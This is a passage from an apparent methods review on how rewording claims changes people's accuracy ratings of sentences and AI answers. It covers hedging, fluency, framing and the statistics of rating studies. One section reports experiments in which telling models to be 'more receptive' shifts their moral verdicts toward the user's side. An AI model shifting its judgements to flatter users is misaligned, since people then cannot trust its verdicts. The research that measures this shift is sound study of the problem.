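| Other scientists | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.23 (not significant) |
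| Other experts | 0.00 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +1.05 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.69 | +0.53 |

Specialists also reacted more strongly to the past tense. Its credibility advantage over general wording was 0.11 points larger among psychologists than among laypeople, and 0.24 points larger among biomedical researchers. Since the average advantage across all groups was only 0.05, laypeople probably found the two wordings almost equally credible. A company that has laypeople rate medical answers could therefore get different results from one that has doctors rate the same answers. Replacing either group with a language model would change the results further.

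It makes sense that specialists found the past tense more credible, because a claim about what happened in one study is easier to support than a claim about people in general. It is more surprising that hedged wording lowered ratings. "Statins might reduce the risk" is a weaker claim than "Statins reduce the risk", so it's at least as likely to be true and should not have been rated lower if participants were judging only the chance that each sentence was true.

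Participants' comments suggest they were judging something else. One wrote of a conclusion with "might" that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". When asked how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size, 64 percent of human participants chose "This study suggests that..." and 6 percent chose the general form. ChatGPT-5 chose the general form 52 percent of the time.

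Each survey had six hedged conclusions. Two used "might" and four used "the study suggests", so the average drop of 0.14 points combines a wording that people disliked with one they preferred. Peters and colleagues think this explains why hedged conclusions scored lower even though most people said they favoured one kind of hedge.

These conclusions came from articles by human scientists, and participants saw each as a single sentence. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested a different way of weakening claims, using AI answers. In the study, 148 people answered questions after reading AI-generated text. One condition replaced details that were probably false with vaguer ones, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Another removed these details. Both changes increased people's trust in the AI without reducing the perceived quality of its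 answers.

The vaguer answers deserved more trust, since the researchers had replaced errors with statements that were not wrong. Vaguer wording and "might" both weaken a claim, although only "might" openly expresses doubt. But the results may differ because Do and Geyer measured trust in the AI, while Peters and colleagues measured the credibility of single sentences.

### More receptive versions of finished answers

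*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment in which people compared original answers with more receptive rewrites, meaning ones that showed more willingness to engage with the other person's point of view. The answers responded to Reddit users who had described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. All the answers, both original and rewritten, said that they were.

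The 200 participants each read five posts from a set of 100. People wrote the original answers for half of the posts, and a language model wrote them for the other half. The rewriting barely changed the length, adding an average of 6.5 words to the human answers and removing an average of 0.6 from the model answers.

Participants rated the receptive versions of human answers 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. For model answers, the difference was only 0.13 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). Participants also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, and said they would rather go to whoever wrote them for advice. These effects were also much larger for human answers. One likely reason is that the models' original answers were already much more receptive, so rewriting them made less difference.

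None of these questions was about accuracy, and a moral verdict can't be checked against an official record. The experiment also kept only the verdict fixed. Receptive language typically includes hedging and points of agreement, so a rewrite could keep the verdict "you were in the wrong" while softening other claims or adding new ones.

Isley and colleagues also found that whether a change of tone alters an answer's content depends on how the change is made. They compared a model's verdicts on stories told from the user's point of view with its verdicts on neutral versions of the same stories. A score of 0.50 meant that the user's point of view made no difference, and higher scores meant that it shifted the verdicts in the user's favour. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its answer first and then revised the tone while keeping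 its original judgement, the score was 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash started at 0.49 and scored 0.54 when told to be more receptive and 0.50 when it revised the tone afterwards.

Hosking and colleagues set the models' tone before they wrote anything. Revising a finished answer is safer, but it can still change how certain a claim sounds. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which tests automatic fact-checking methods, the instruction for paraphrasing answers requires full accuracy, completeness and meaning but doesn't cover certainty. A model following it might therefore change "may" to "is".

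Researchers can check whether rewording changes how confident a text sounds by asking people. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 participants compared human-written scientific findings with a language model's versions of the same claims and said which text sounded more confident. They didn't know that a model had written one of the texts. Researchers studying wording could run the same test on their rewrites before collecting accuracy ratings.

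### The missing experiment on AI answers

A limited search of preprints found no experiment in which people rated the accuracy of active and passive versions of AI answers. Relevant studies may exist, because the search didn't cover psychology journals or look for reversed comparisons by name. The experiments on tone don't show whether such rewording changes accuracy ratings, because they either changed the claims or asked about something other than accuracy.

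*Chatbots language design* (2021) found that people rated a chatbot's answers as less credible when the answers contained more conditional clauses ("if you like museums..."). Offering options may have made the chatbot sound unsure of its information. However, the study didn't directly test the effect of rewording the same answer, because it found only an association, and adding a conditional clause changes what a sentence claims.

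Chataigner and colleagues studied switching between active and passive voice in the text given to models, not in the models' answers. Their annotators often disagreed about which paraphrases were acceptable. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, was 0.51 for voice changes made by ChatGPT and 0.33 for those made by DeepSeek. Most disagreements across all kinds of paraphrase were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so a study of AI answers would have to screen out awkward passives.

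Until someone runs this experiment with AI answers, studies of human-written sentences are the best available guide. "Brandt won fewer votes than Alvarez" means the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it, so there is no obvious reason why the preference for "more" should disappear if raters see the sentence alone and judge it from memory. Researchers could reasonably expect an effect in the same direction and design a study to test for it.

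The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to AI answers, partly because they are usually longer than the test sentences. Suppose reversing the comparison in one sentence lowers that sentence's rating by 8 points out of 100. If raters score a ten-sentence answer by averaging their impressions of its sentences, the same change will lower the answer's rating by only 0.8 points. The drop could be larger if the reversed comparison is the answer's main conclusion.

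The effect may also be smaller among raters who can look up the facts, but they may not check carefully. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were told to use Wikipedia or Google, and still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did.

People's opinions of AI could also affect their judgements. Someone who distrusts chatbots might read an unusual phrase as a sign of a mistake, while someone who trusts them might not notice the phrase. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same pairs of sentences, but telling half the participants that an AI wrote them and the other half that a person did. If the wording effect were the same in both groups, researchers would have better grounds for applying the older results to AI answers.

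## Collecting ratings and separating wording from noise

To measure a wording effect, a researcher needs pairs of rewrites, people to rate them, and an estimate of how much those people's ratings would vary even if the wording stayed the same, which is the easiest of the three to forget.

### Who sees which wording

In the simplest design, each rater sees one wording. Half read "Alvarez won more votes than Brandt", half read "Brandt won fewer votes than Alvarez", and the researcher compares the two averages. Raters can't guess that the study is about wording, because they have no second version to compare. But the researcher can't tell how many people the wording affected. If 65 percent of one group say "true" and 55 percent of the other do, perhaps 10 percent of people would have changed their answer under the other wording, or perhaps 30 percent would have changed it one way and 20 percent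 the other.

Showing both wordings to the same people answers that question and removes the differences between two groups of raters. But raters who remember their first rating may repeat it, which makes both the wording effect and the noise look smaller than they are. Waiting a few days before showing the second version helps, as does showing many other claims in between.

Raters can also see the two versions side by side. If they can answer "equally accurate", this is a good way to test whether people recognise that the sentences mean the same thing. It doesn't measure a wording effect well, because someone who would have doubted the "fewer" version on its own can see at once that it matches the other one. People reading an AI answer also normally see only one version.

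A common compromise is to use many claims and two groups of raters. The first group reads half the claims in wording A and the other half in wording B, and the second group gets the reverse. Every rater then sees both kinds of wording and every claim appears in both, but nobody reads the same claim twice.

### Scales, lookup and false claims

A true-or-false question misses any change in confidence that doesn't change the rater's answer. A rater whose confidence in a statement drops from 90 to 70 percent will probably still call it true. A scale from 0 to 100 records the drop, but two people who are equally confident may give different numbers, and almost everyone's rating will move a few points when they rate the same statement again. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) advise researchers in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* to choose the response scale that fits their theory of how people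 make the judgement. For example, sentences like the one about the King of France may call for a "can't say" option.

When raters can't look anything up, their ratings show only how wording affects what they believe from memory. Allowing lookup means wording can also affect whether they check, so it helps to record who did. Researchers can also show every rater the evidence, such as the official vote count, next to the sentence. Differences in knowledge then matter much less, and any remaining effect of wording comes from how people read the sentence and compare it with the facts.

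As with the statements about Magellan and Columbus, a study needs both true and false claims. They should be equal in number, and the false ones should appear in both wordings too:

| | "More" | "Fewer" |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Alvarez won more votes than Brandt." | "Brandt won fewer votes than Alvarez." |
| False | "Brandt won more votes than Alvarez." | "Alvarez won fewer votes than Brandt." |

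An equal split of true and false answers keeps raters from learning to favour "true". It also makes the study somewhat less realistic, because people who expect an AI model to be right most of the time may lean further towards "true" than the study's raters do.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's three kinds of reliability. Stability is a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings, reproducibility is agreement between raters, and accuracy is agreement with a known standard. Raters can do well on one and badly on another. For example, raters who all believe the same myth will agree with each other and with their own earlier ratings, but they will still be wrong.

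The share of ratings on which two people agree can be misleading, because they will agree on many by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 84 percent of claims. If each says "true" half the time, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.68. If each says "true" 90 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.11. The same 84 percent can mean fairly good agreement or almost none beyond chance. James (2026) discusses this problem of unbalanced labels in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, and recommends reporting confidence intervals and looking at the pattern of disagreements as well as a single figure.

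Low agreement between raters can reflect legitimate differences in judgement as well as errors, and agreement statistics count both in the same way. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled how one sentence bears on the truth of another, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. Some disagreements were legitimate, but errors were often hidden among them.

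For a study of wording, each rater's agreement with their own earlier verdicts matters more, because it shows how often people change their verdict on an identical sentence. Researchers usually measure this by showing people the same items again later. The repeats take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* warns that longer sessions make people careless, distracted or less strict as they tire.

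The amount of noise depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled the topics of news articles twice, with a self-agreement of about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the same task. The people who compared whole answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* seem to have been less consistent.

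The choice of items to repeat also matters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their first scores had differed by less than 3 points on some of these texts and by more than 50 on others. In the second round, the annotators agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.678) than either did with their own first scores. Part of this probably comes from how the researchers picked the texts. A very large disagreement often means that at least one score was a slip, and people seldom make the same slip twice. To estimate ordinary noise, researchers should repeat a random selection of claims, whether or not the first ratings looked odd.

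### A worked example

Suppose 400 people judge whether a single claim is true or false, then judge it again a few days later. The control group, 200 of them, sees the same wording both times. The other 200 see wording A once and wording B once, with half of them seeing A first.

In the control group, 24 people change their verdict. Twelve go from "true" to "false", and twelve go from "false" to "true". In the other group, 40 people give different verdicts:

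| | "True" under B | "False" under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" under A | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| "False" under A | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Twenty percent of people changed their verdicts when the answer was reworded, but 12 percent of the control group changed theirs without any rewording, so the rewording probably didn't cause all of the changes. The 20 percent figure also doesn't show whether one wording had an advantage, because it would be the same if 20 people had changed in each direction.

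The wording effect is the difference between the shares who said "true". That was 130 of 200 under A, or 65 percent, and 110 of 200 under B, or 55 percent. People who gave the same verdict twice add equally to both shares, so only those who changed make a difference:

net shift = (30 − 10) ÷ 200 = 10 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain this, imagine that wording makes no difference. Each of the 40 people who changed would then be as likely to favour A as B, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. The expected split is 20 each way, with a standard deviation of √40 ÷ 2, or about 3.16. The actual figure of 30 is 10 above the expected 20, which is 3.16 standard deviations. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses the square of that number:

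McNemar statistic = (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 400 ÷ 40 = 10

If wording made no difference, a result at least this large would occur in about one in 640 studies (p ≈ .0016). For the control group, the statistic is (12 − 12)² ÷ 24 = 0. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the shift is 4 to 16 points, so the study shows that A has an advantage but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

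Subtracting the control group's 12 percent from the 20 percent doesn't give the wording effect either. If wording had made no difference, we would have expected about 12 changes in each direction. There were 18 more than that in favour of A and 2 fewer in favour of B. The subtraction counts these as 18 − 2 = 16 extra changes, or 8 percent of the group. But both differences favour A, so the net shift is 18 + 2 = 20 people, or 10 percent.

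The 8 percent is still useful for finding effects that cancel out. If the 40 changes had been 20 in each direction, the net shift and the McNemar statistic would both be zero, but people would still have changed their verdicts more often than the control group did. That could happen if wording A appealed to Alvarez's supporters and put off Brandt's. A researcher who suspects this should compare the two groups' rates of change, then check which kinds of rater moved in each direction.

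The control group also shows whether verdicts drift over time. If everyone in the other group had seen A first and become stricter by the second session, A would have received more "true" verdicts just because it came first. Equal numbers of changes in each direction in the control group suggest there was no such drift, and showing A first to only half the raters keeps any drift from favouring A.

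An ordinary chi-square test would be wrong here. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, explains that the test assumes independent observations, whereas these come in pairs from the same people. For 130 out of 200 and 110 out of 200, the test gives a statistic of 4.17 instead of 10 because it treats the lasting differences between people as noise.

When few people change their verdicts, the choice between versions of McNemar's test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study of 21 children in which seven changed one way and one changed the other. The standard version gives p = .034, but the exact version, usually recommended for small samples, gives .070. The researchers compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with no real effect, using the conventional 5 percent limit on false alarms. The exact version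 and the standard version with a continuity correction, a common adjustment, were both needlessly cautious. The researchers recommend the mid-p test, a modified exact test that never exceeded the limit in these scenarios and gives .039 for the children. They also consider the standard version acceptable if slightly exceeding the limit is tolerable. With 40 changed verdicts, the choice hardly matters.

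Researchers can use the same arithmetic to decide how many raters to recruit. Skylark's true-or-false studies found a gap of 16 points for environmental comparisons and none for land use, so researchers can't count on a large effect. If 20 percent of people change their verdicts, a study needs about 155 raters for an 80 percent chance of detecting a net shift of 10 points, and about 625 for a shift of 5.

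### Why the claims are a sample too

All 400 raters in the example judged the same claim, so the study supports a conclusion about how people in general respond to two wordings of that claim, but not about how they would respond to similar wordings of a different claim. Researchers usually want to know how "more" and "fewer" affect judgements in general, and for that question the sample size is one, because the study tested only one claim.

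The psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem in the title of a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise his argument in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explaining that words and sentences have quirks just as people do, so a study has to allow for both. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that no researcher could list every possible sentence, so the ones in an experiment must be a sample.

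Barr and colleagues explain the statistics with a taste test for cats. A manufacturer records 56 meals and finds that the cats ate more of one recipe, but only seven cats took part. Because each cat has its own tastes, the 56 meals provide weaker evidence about cats in general than meals from 56 different cats would. Claims in a rating study are like the cats, so a thousand ratings of eight claims are still evidence about only eight claims.

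Suppose that, across all the comparisons an AI model might make, swapping "more" for "fewer" raises some ratings and lowers others, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who picks eight comparisons at random will typically find an average effect of about 10 ÷ √8 = 3.5 points in one direction or the other. Even with 10,000 raters, this error would remain, because the researcher would measure the average for those eight comparisons very precisely and become confident in a general effect that doesn't exist. With 80 comparisons, the typical error falls to 1.1 points.

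### Saying "true" more often, or telling true from false less well

Rewording an answer may change how readily people say "true", how well they tell true claims from false ones, or both. In the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) explains that observed accuracy depends on both of these, and that the theory provides a separate measure for each.

Signal detection theory assumes that every claim gives a rater some feeling of how true it is. True claims tend to produce a stronger feeling than false ones, but the two overlap. The rater says "true" when the feeling passes a threshold, called the criterion. The distance between the average feelings for true and false claims is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell them apart.

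To calculate both, we need z, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 69 percent becomes 0.5 and 84 percent becomes 1.

d′ = z(share of true claims called "true") − z(share of false claims called "true")

criterion = −½ × [z(share of true claims called "true") + z(share of false claims called "true")]

A negative criterion means that people lean towards "true". Here are invented results for a plain wording and two rewrites of it:

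| Wording | True claims called "true" | False claims called "true" | Correct overall | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rewrite 1 | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Rewrite 2 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |

Rewrite 1 makes every claim more believable. People can still tell true claims from false ones as well as before, since d′ hasn't changed, but they now accept half of the false ones. Rewrite 2 makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones, as a confusing sentence might, without making them more or less inclined to accept claims overall.

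Overall accuracy drops by only 2 points, so it would hide most of the first effect. A study that used only true claims would be even more misleading, because it would show Rewrite 1 improving accuracy by 15 points when the rewrite only made people say "true" more often. With only false claims, the same rewrite would seem to reduce accuracy by 19 points.

The two figures, 15 and 19, also show why comparing raw percentages is risky. The rewrite moved true and false claims by the same amount, 0.5 on the z scale. The percentages differ because the bell curve is taller in the middle, so the same shift raises 31 percent by 19 points but 69 percent by only 15.

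### A model for many raters and many claims

A mixed model can estimate both kinds of change at once while treating raters and claims as samples. Suppose wording is coded as +½ for A and −½ for B, and truth as +½ for true claims and −½ for false ones. Then, for one rater's answer to one claim:

z(chance of saying "true") = b₀ + b₁ × wording + b₂ × truth + b₃ × wording × truth + rater's adjustments + claim's adjustments

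Each of the four numbers has a plain meaning:

- b₀ is the general tendency to say "true".
- b₁ is how much more people lean towards "true" with wording A than with B.
- b₂ is d′, averaged over the two wordings.
- b₃, the interaction, is how much larger d′ is with A than with B.

If A were Rewrite 1 and B were the plain wording from the table, b₁ would be 0.5 and b₃ would be 0. If A were Rewrite 2 instead, b₁ would be 0 and b₃ would be −0.5.

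The adjustments make this a "mixed" model. Some raters say "true" more readily than others, and some claims sound more plausible, so each rater and each claim gets its own starting point. Wording may also affect some raters and claims more than others, so each gets its own wording effect as well. In the notation of the statistics program R, the model is:

`says_true ~ wording * truth + (wording * truth | rater) + (wording | claim)`

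This formula has no claim-level adjustment for truth because each claim is either true or false, never both. If each true claim has a false counterpart on the same subject, as the claim about Alvarez's victory does, the model should also group each pair together.

Researchers often include the separate starting points but leave out the separate wording effects. Barr and colleagues warn that this can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. The shortened model treats differences in how raters and claims respond to wording as independent noise, so it understates the uncertainty in its estimates. In the earlier example of eight claims with a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers using this model would probably report a general effect.

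Zloteanu and Vuorre, who work on lie detection, show how much uncertainty researchers can find by using a fuller model. They simulated data resembling a real experiment, with 106 judges who each classified 40 videos, half of which showed someone lying. The judges leaned towards "truth", with a criterion of 0.27 for calling something a lie. Their d′ was 0.00, with a 95 percent interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Even with 4,240 judgements, it was unclear whether the average judge could spot lies at all, because the judges differed so much from one another. The researchers add that some people look honest whatever they say. Claims can also sound true whether or not they are.

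The mixed model can also estimate the ability of a rater who accepts every true claim and rejects every false one. The ordinary formula can't calculate d′ for this rater because 100 percent has no finite z-score, but the mixed model bases its estimate partly on the other raters' results.

### Changing the question changes the answers

Raters respond to the question as well as to the sentence they are judging. To test whether a sentence is true in a situation, linguists commonly show people a picture and ask if the sentence is true of it, or state a fact and ask if the sentence follows from it.

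The two methods once seemed to give very different results. Coppock's *Truth value judgments vs. validity judgments* describes a 2010 study by Geurts and others in which Dutch participants judged whether one sentence followed from another. Everyone agreed that if Berta had three beers, she had "more than two". Only half agreed that she had "at least three", although for whole beers the two phrases are true in the same cases. One likely reason is that "at least three" suggests that the speaker doesn't know the exact number. But when Coppock and Brochhagen showed people pictures of objects and asked about similar sentences, almost everyone accepted "at least".

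The studies also differed in language, sentence structure and recruitment. Coppock therefore turned the sentences from the picture experiments into inferences, such as "There are four bananas. Therefore, there are at least four bananas." Almost everyone accepted these, with or without a picture, so asking about inference instead of truth wasn't enough to reproduce the earlier gap.

The type of question did seem to matter for one odd kind of sentence, such as saying there are "at most six" mugs when there are five. This is true, but one participant called a similar sentence "Technically true, but a very weird thing to say". Coppock's regression estimates imply that people accepted such sentences about 77 percent of the time when judging pictures and 46 percent when judging inferences. But in another picture experiment, which also included the more natural "at most five" for five objects, people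 accepted the odd version only 44 percent of the time. The other statements in a study may therefore affect judgements as much as the type of question does.

The averages also concealed a split between raters in the inference task, where some people consistently accepted the odd sentences and others consistently rejected them. Most people had made up their minds, but the overall acceptance rate of about half could be mistaken for guessing. A histogram of each rater's answers would reveal the split. Repeating some sentences would too, because only people who were guessing would change their verdicts.

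Coppock couldn't explain why the 2010 result did not appear, especially as Cummins and Katsos had found it again with 15 English speakers in Cambridge, 62 percent of whom accepted "at least three". Cummins and Katsos had asked participants whether the first sentence "implied" the second. Coppock suspects that this wording may have made a difference, since "imply" can mean "suggest" in everyday English.

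Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested changes to instructions more systematically in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They gave people and five language models the same labelling tasks with the same altered instructions. People rated how offensive some texts were and named the emotion in others. For each task, the researchers compared nine altered versions of the instructions with the original. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version per task.

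Of the 18 alterations, 8 significantly changed people's answers:

| Task | Changed people's answers | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Reversing the order of the labels, making labels stronger or weaker, changing the number of labels, adding definitions, asking for a confidence score | Misspelling a label, capitalising labels, changing a conjunction, "be careful" |
| Emotion | Replacing labels with synonyms, misspelling labels, "be careful" | Shuffling the labels, capitalising them, changing a conjunction, adding a definition, asking for a confidence score or an explanation |

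New sets of labels also had some of the largest effects on the models. Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than models with misspellings and reversed labels, but reversing the labels still changed people's ratings of offensiveness. A researcher who puts "inaccurate" first for one wording and "accurate" first for the other could therefore create a difference in ratings that the wording of the answers didn't cause.

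These significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat every answer as independent. Each person labelled about 20 texts under a single version of the instructions, so one unusually strict rater could affect all of those answers. A mixed model with adjustments for each rater would address this. The tasks were also more subjective than judging facts, and Li and colleagues recommend repeating the work with objective tasks.

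They also measured how far the answers to each altered version differed from the answers to the original, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This may not mean that people were more easily influenced, because their figure hardly depended on the alteration. When rating offensiveness, people's answers differed by 0.31 after a conjunction change, an edit as small as adding "or" before the last label, and by only 0.35 after the most disruptive change. For the models, the same two edits produced differences of 0.03 to 0.10 and 0.35 to 0.57.

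Li and colleagues point out that they had 100 answers per text from each model but only 10 from people, and that small samples can look different by chance. Most of the 0.32 may be this kind of noise. They could have checked by giving the original instructions to a second group of ten people per text and measuring how far the two groups' answers differed.

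## Deciding why ratings moved and whether the raters erred

Suppose raters score "Cigarette smoking is more harmful than pipe smoking" 8 points higher than "Pipe smoking is less harmful than cigarette smoking". The researchers have ruled out noise, and the two sentences pass the entailment check. They still don't know why the ratings differ or whether anybody made a mistake.

The change in ratings has three main explanations. The "more harmful" version may be easier to read and therefore feel truer. The "less harmful" version may suggest something raters don't believe, such as that pipe smoking does little harm. Or the two versions may draw attention to different things. The cause matters because a rater who objects to a false suggestion has a better excuse than one who prefers a sentence because it is easier to read.

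### Easy sentences feel true

People often have to judge statements they can't check, so they use whatever clues they have, including how easy a statement is to take in. Ease is a fairly good sign of truth if people hear true statements more often than false ones, because the true ones will then be more familiar and easier to read. But ease also depends on things unrelated to truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several, including the contrast between text and background, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

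Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used colour contrast to test whether ease of reading alone affects belief. They showed 229 students 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were somewhat harder to read. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

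Changing the colour of a statement doesn't change its claim, what it suggests or which city it mentions first, so the experiment is better evidence for an effect of fluency than any study of rewording could be. However, the effect was small (d = 0.13). Repeating a statement also makes it easier to take in, and Dechêne and colleagues found an average effect of 0.49 when they combined 70 studies of repetition in 2010.

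People can also learn to associate ease with falseness, as Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to do in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*. The usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when participants learned from repeated statements than from differences in colour contrast.

Ease of reading may still explain little of a particular wording effect, as Skylark's reading times suggest. Hilbig explains the preference for bad news with a version of the same account, based on ease of recall instead of ease of reading.

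### What a choice of words gives away

A glass that holds half its capacity is both half full and half empty. In experiments by McKenzie and Nelson (2003), people were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full. Listeners seemed to know this, because they were more likely to guess that a glass had started full when they heard it called "half empty".

In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe a version with real water. They gave each participant a full glass and an empty one. "Just to get things started", they asked some participants to pour water from one to the other and place "a half-full cup" on a marked square, and asked others to place "a half-empty cup" there. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. Follow-up questions showed that they hadn't realised the experiment was about how they interpreted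 words. The wording had the same effect with cups that were a quarter or three-quarters full.

Another of their experiments shows how much a listener can learn. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had five black sides and one white one. When black came up three times, 83 percent of people whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with only 36 percent of those whose die had five.

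Suppose a listener thinks the two dice equally likely and hears "black came up three times out of six". The chance that the die has only one black side is then:

0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70 percent

If the speaker reports three white results instead, the chance is 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 percent. Both reports are true of the same six rolls, but they give the listener good reason to draw different conclusions about the die.

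The general rule is that if speakers are more likely to choose wording A when some condition C holds, hearing A should make a listener more confident of C than hearing B would. In symbols, where P(x | y) means the probability of x given y:

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Sher and McKenzie argue that a listener can draw different conclusions from logically equivalent sentences, because the listener also learns which sentence the speaker said. If A and B are equivalent, anything that follows from A also follows from B, but the speaker having said A is not equivalent to the speaker having said B. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) introduced the term *information equivalence* for a stricter kind of sameness. Two wordings have it only if the listener learns nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between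 them.

A choice of words can also reveal an opinion. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record. People were much more likely to give the team's success rate, instead of its failure rate, if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was incompetent, even though the record was the same in both cases.

*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such inferences are enough to change people's evaluations. Students imagined recruiting a basketball player who "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots" and rated his value from 0 to 10. His average rating was 4.93 with "made" and 3.42 with "missed".

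Another group read one of these descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" thought typical players make 42 percent of their shots, while those who read "missed" thought they make 49 percent. Leong and colleagues then gave each estimate to a new person, who also read that the player made 40 percent of his shots and missed 60 percent. The new raters gave the player 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". They had all read the same description, so the estimates alone could produce a difference in ratings (d = 0.40, compared with 0.81 for the original wordings).

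If people use wording to guess what is typical, those who already know should need it less. In a second experiment, with 364 people, the gap between "made" and "missed" was 2.27 points among those who got no answers right in a basketball quiz and 0.56 among those who got all six right, according to the fitted model. Basketball knowledge made no difference to how they responded to a medical treatment described by its survival or death rate. In further analysis, however, the basketball pattern appeared only among women, and men showed no wording effect whatever their quiz score.

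These experiments measured how good people thought something was. A player who makes 40 percent of his shots is more valuable if other players make 30 percent, but that doesn't make the sentence reporting his record more accurate. Implied information can change an accuracy rating only if raters treat it as part of what they are judging or as a clue to whether the claim is true.

### When "shorter than" suggests that both are short

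You can ask "How tall is Beth?" about someone of any height, but "How short is Beth?" suggests that you already think she's short. Linguists call "tall" the *unmarked* word in this pair and "short" the *marked* one. Because the unmarked word works for any height, a listener may wonder why a speaker chose the marked one.

Readers can infer little from "Ann is taller than Beth" about whether either woman is tall. "Beth is shorter than Ann" is true in the same circumstances, but it can weakly suggest that both are short. Context can remove that suggestion. A basketball commentator can call one two-metre player shorter than another without anyone thinking that either is short. "Beth is as short as Ann" suggests more strongly that both women are short.

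Skylark suspected that "less harmful" has a similar effect. A doctor who agrees that cigarettes are worse than pipes may still read "Pipe smoking is less harmful than cigarette smoking" as reassurance about pipes, which also cause cancer, so she might give it 60 out of 100. She might give 90 to "Cigarette smoking is more harmful than pipe smoking", which suggests, if anything, that both are harmful.

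The two scores don't show why she rated one version lower, but asking her could. If she answers "pipes cause cancer too", she is rejecting the suggestion. If she answers "I don't think cigarettes are worse", she is rejecting the claim, and should have rejected it in both versions.

### What a sentence puts in the foreground

The linguist Ronald Langacker uses the word *construal* for people's ability to describe the same situation in different ways. In his analysis, a sentence relating two things usually treats one as the main figure and the other as a point of reference. Leonard Talmy illustrated this with "The bike is near the house" and "The house is near the bike". Both sentences describe the same distance, but the second sounds odd because people normally use large, fixed things to locate small, movable ones.

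If readers picture a situation around whatever the sentence puts in the foreground, they may also check that part most carefully. This would explain why emphasising Moses's name helped people notice the mistake about the Ark, and it resembles Strawson's explanation of the King of France sentences. One version of the smoking example starts with cigarettes, whose dangers come readily to mind, and the other starts with pipes, which people may know less about.

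In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people judged statements more likely to be true when they were worded concretely. For example, people gave "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" higher ratings than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, because Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.) The proposed reason is that "wrote", unlike "is by", describes an action readers can picture.

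The result hasn't held up well. In 2019, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with the original materials, translated from German, and with advice from Hansen. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The effect sizes below divide the average difference between a person's ratings of concrete and abstract statements by the standard deviation of those differences:

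| Experiment | People analysed | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Repeated in classrooms in the UK and US | 246 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Repeated online | 220 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

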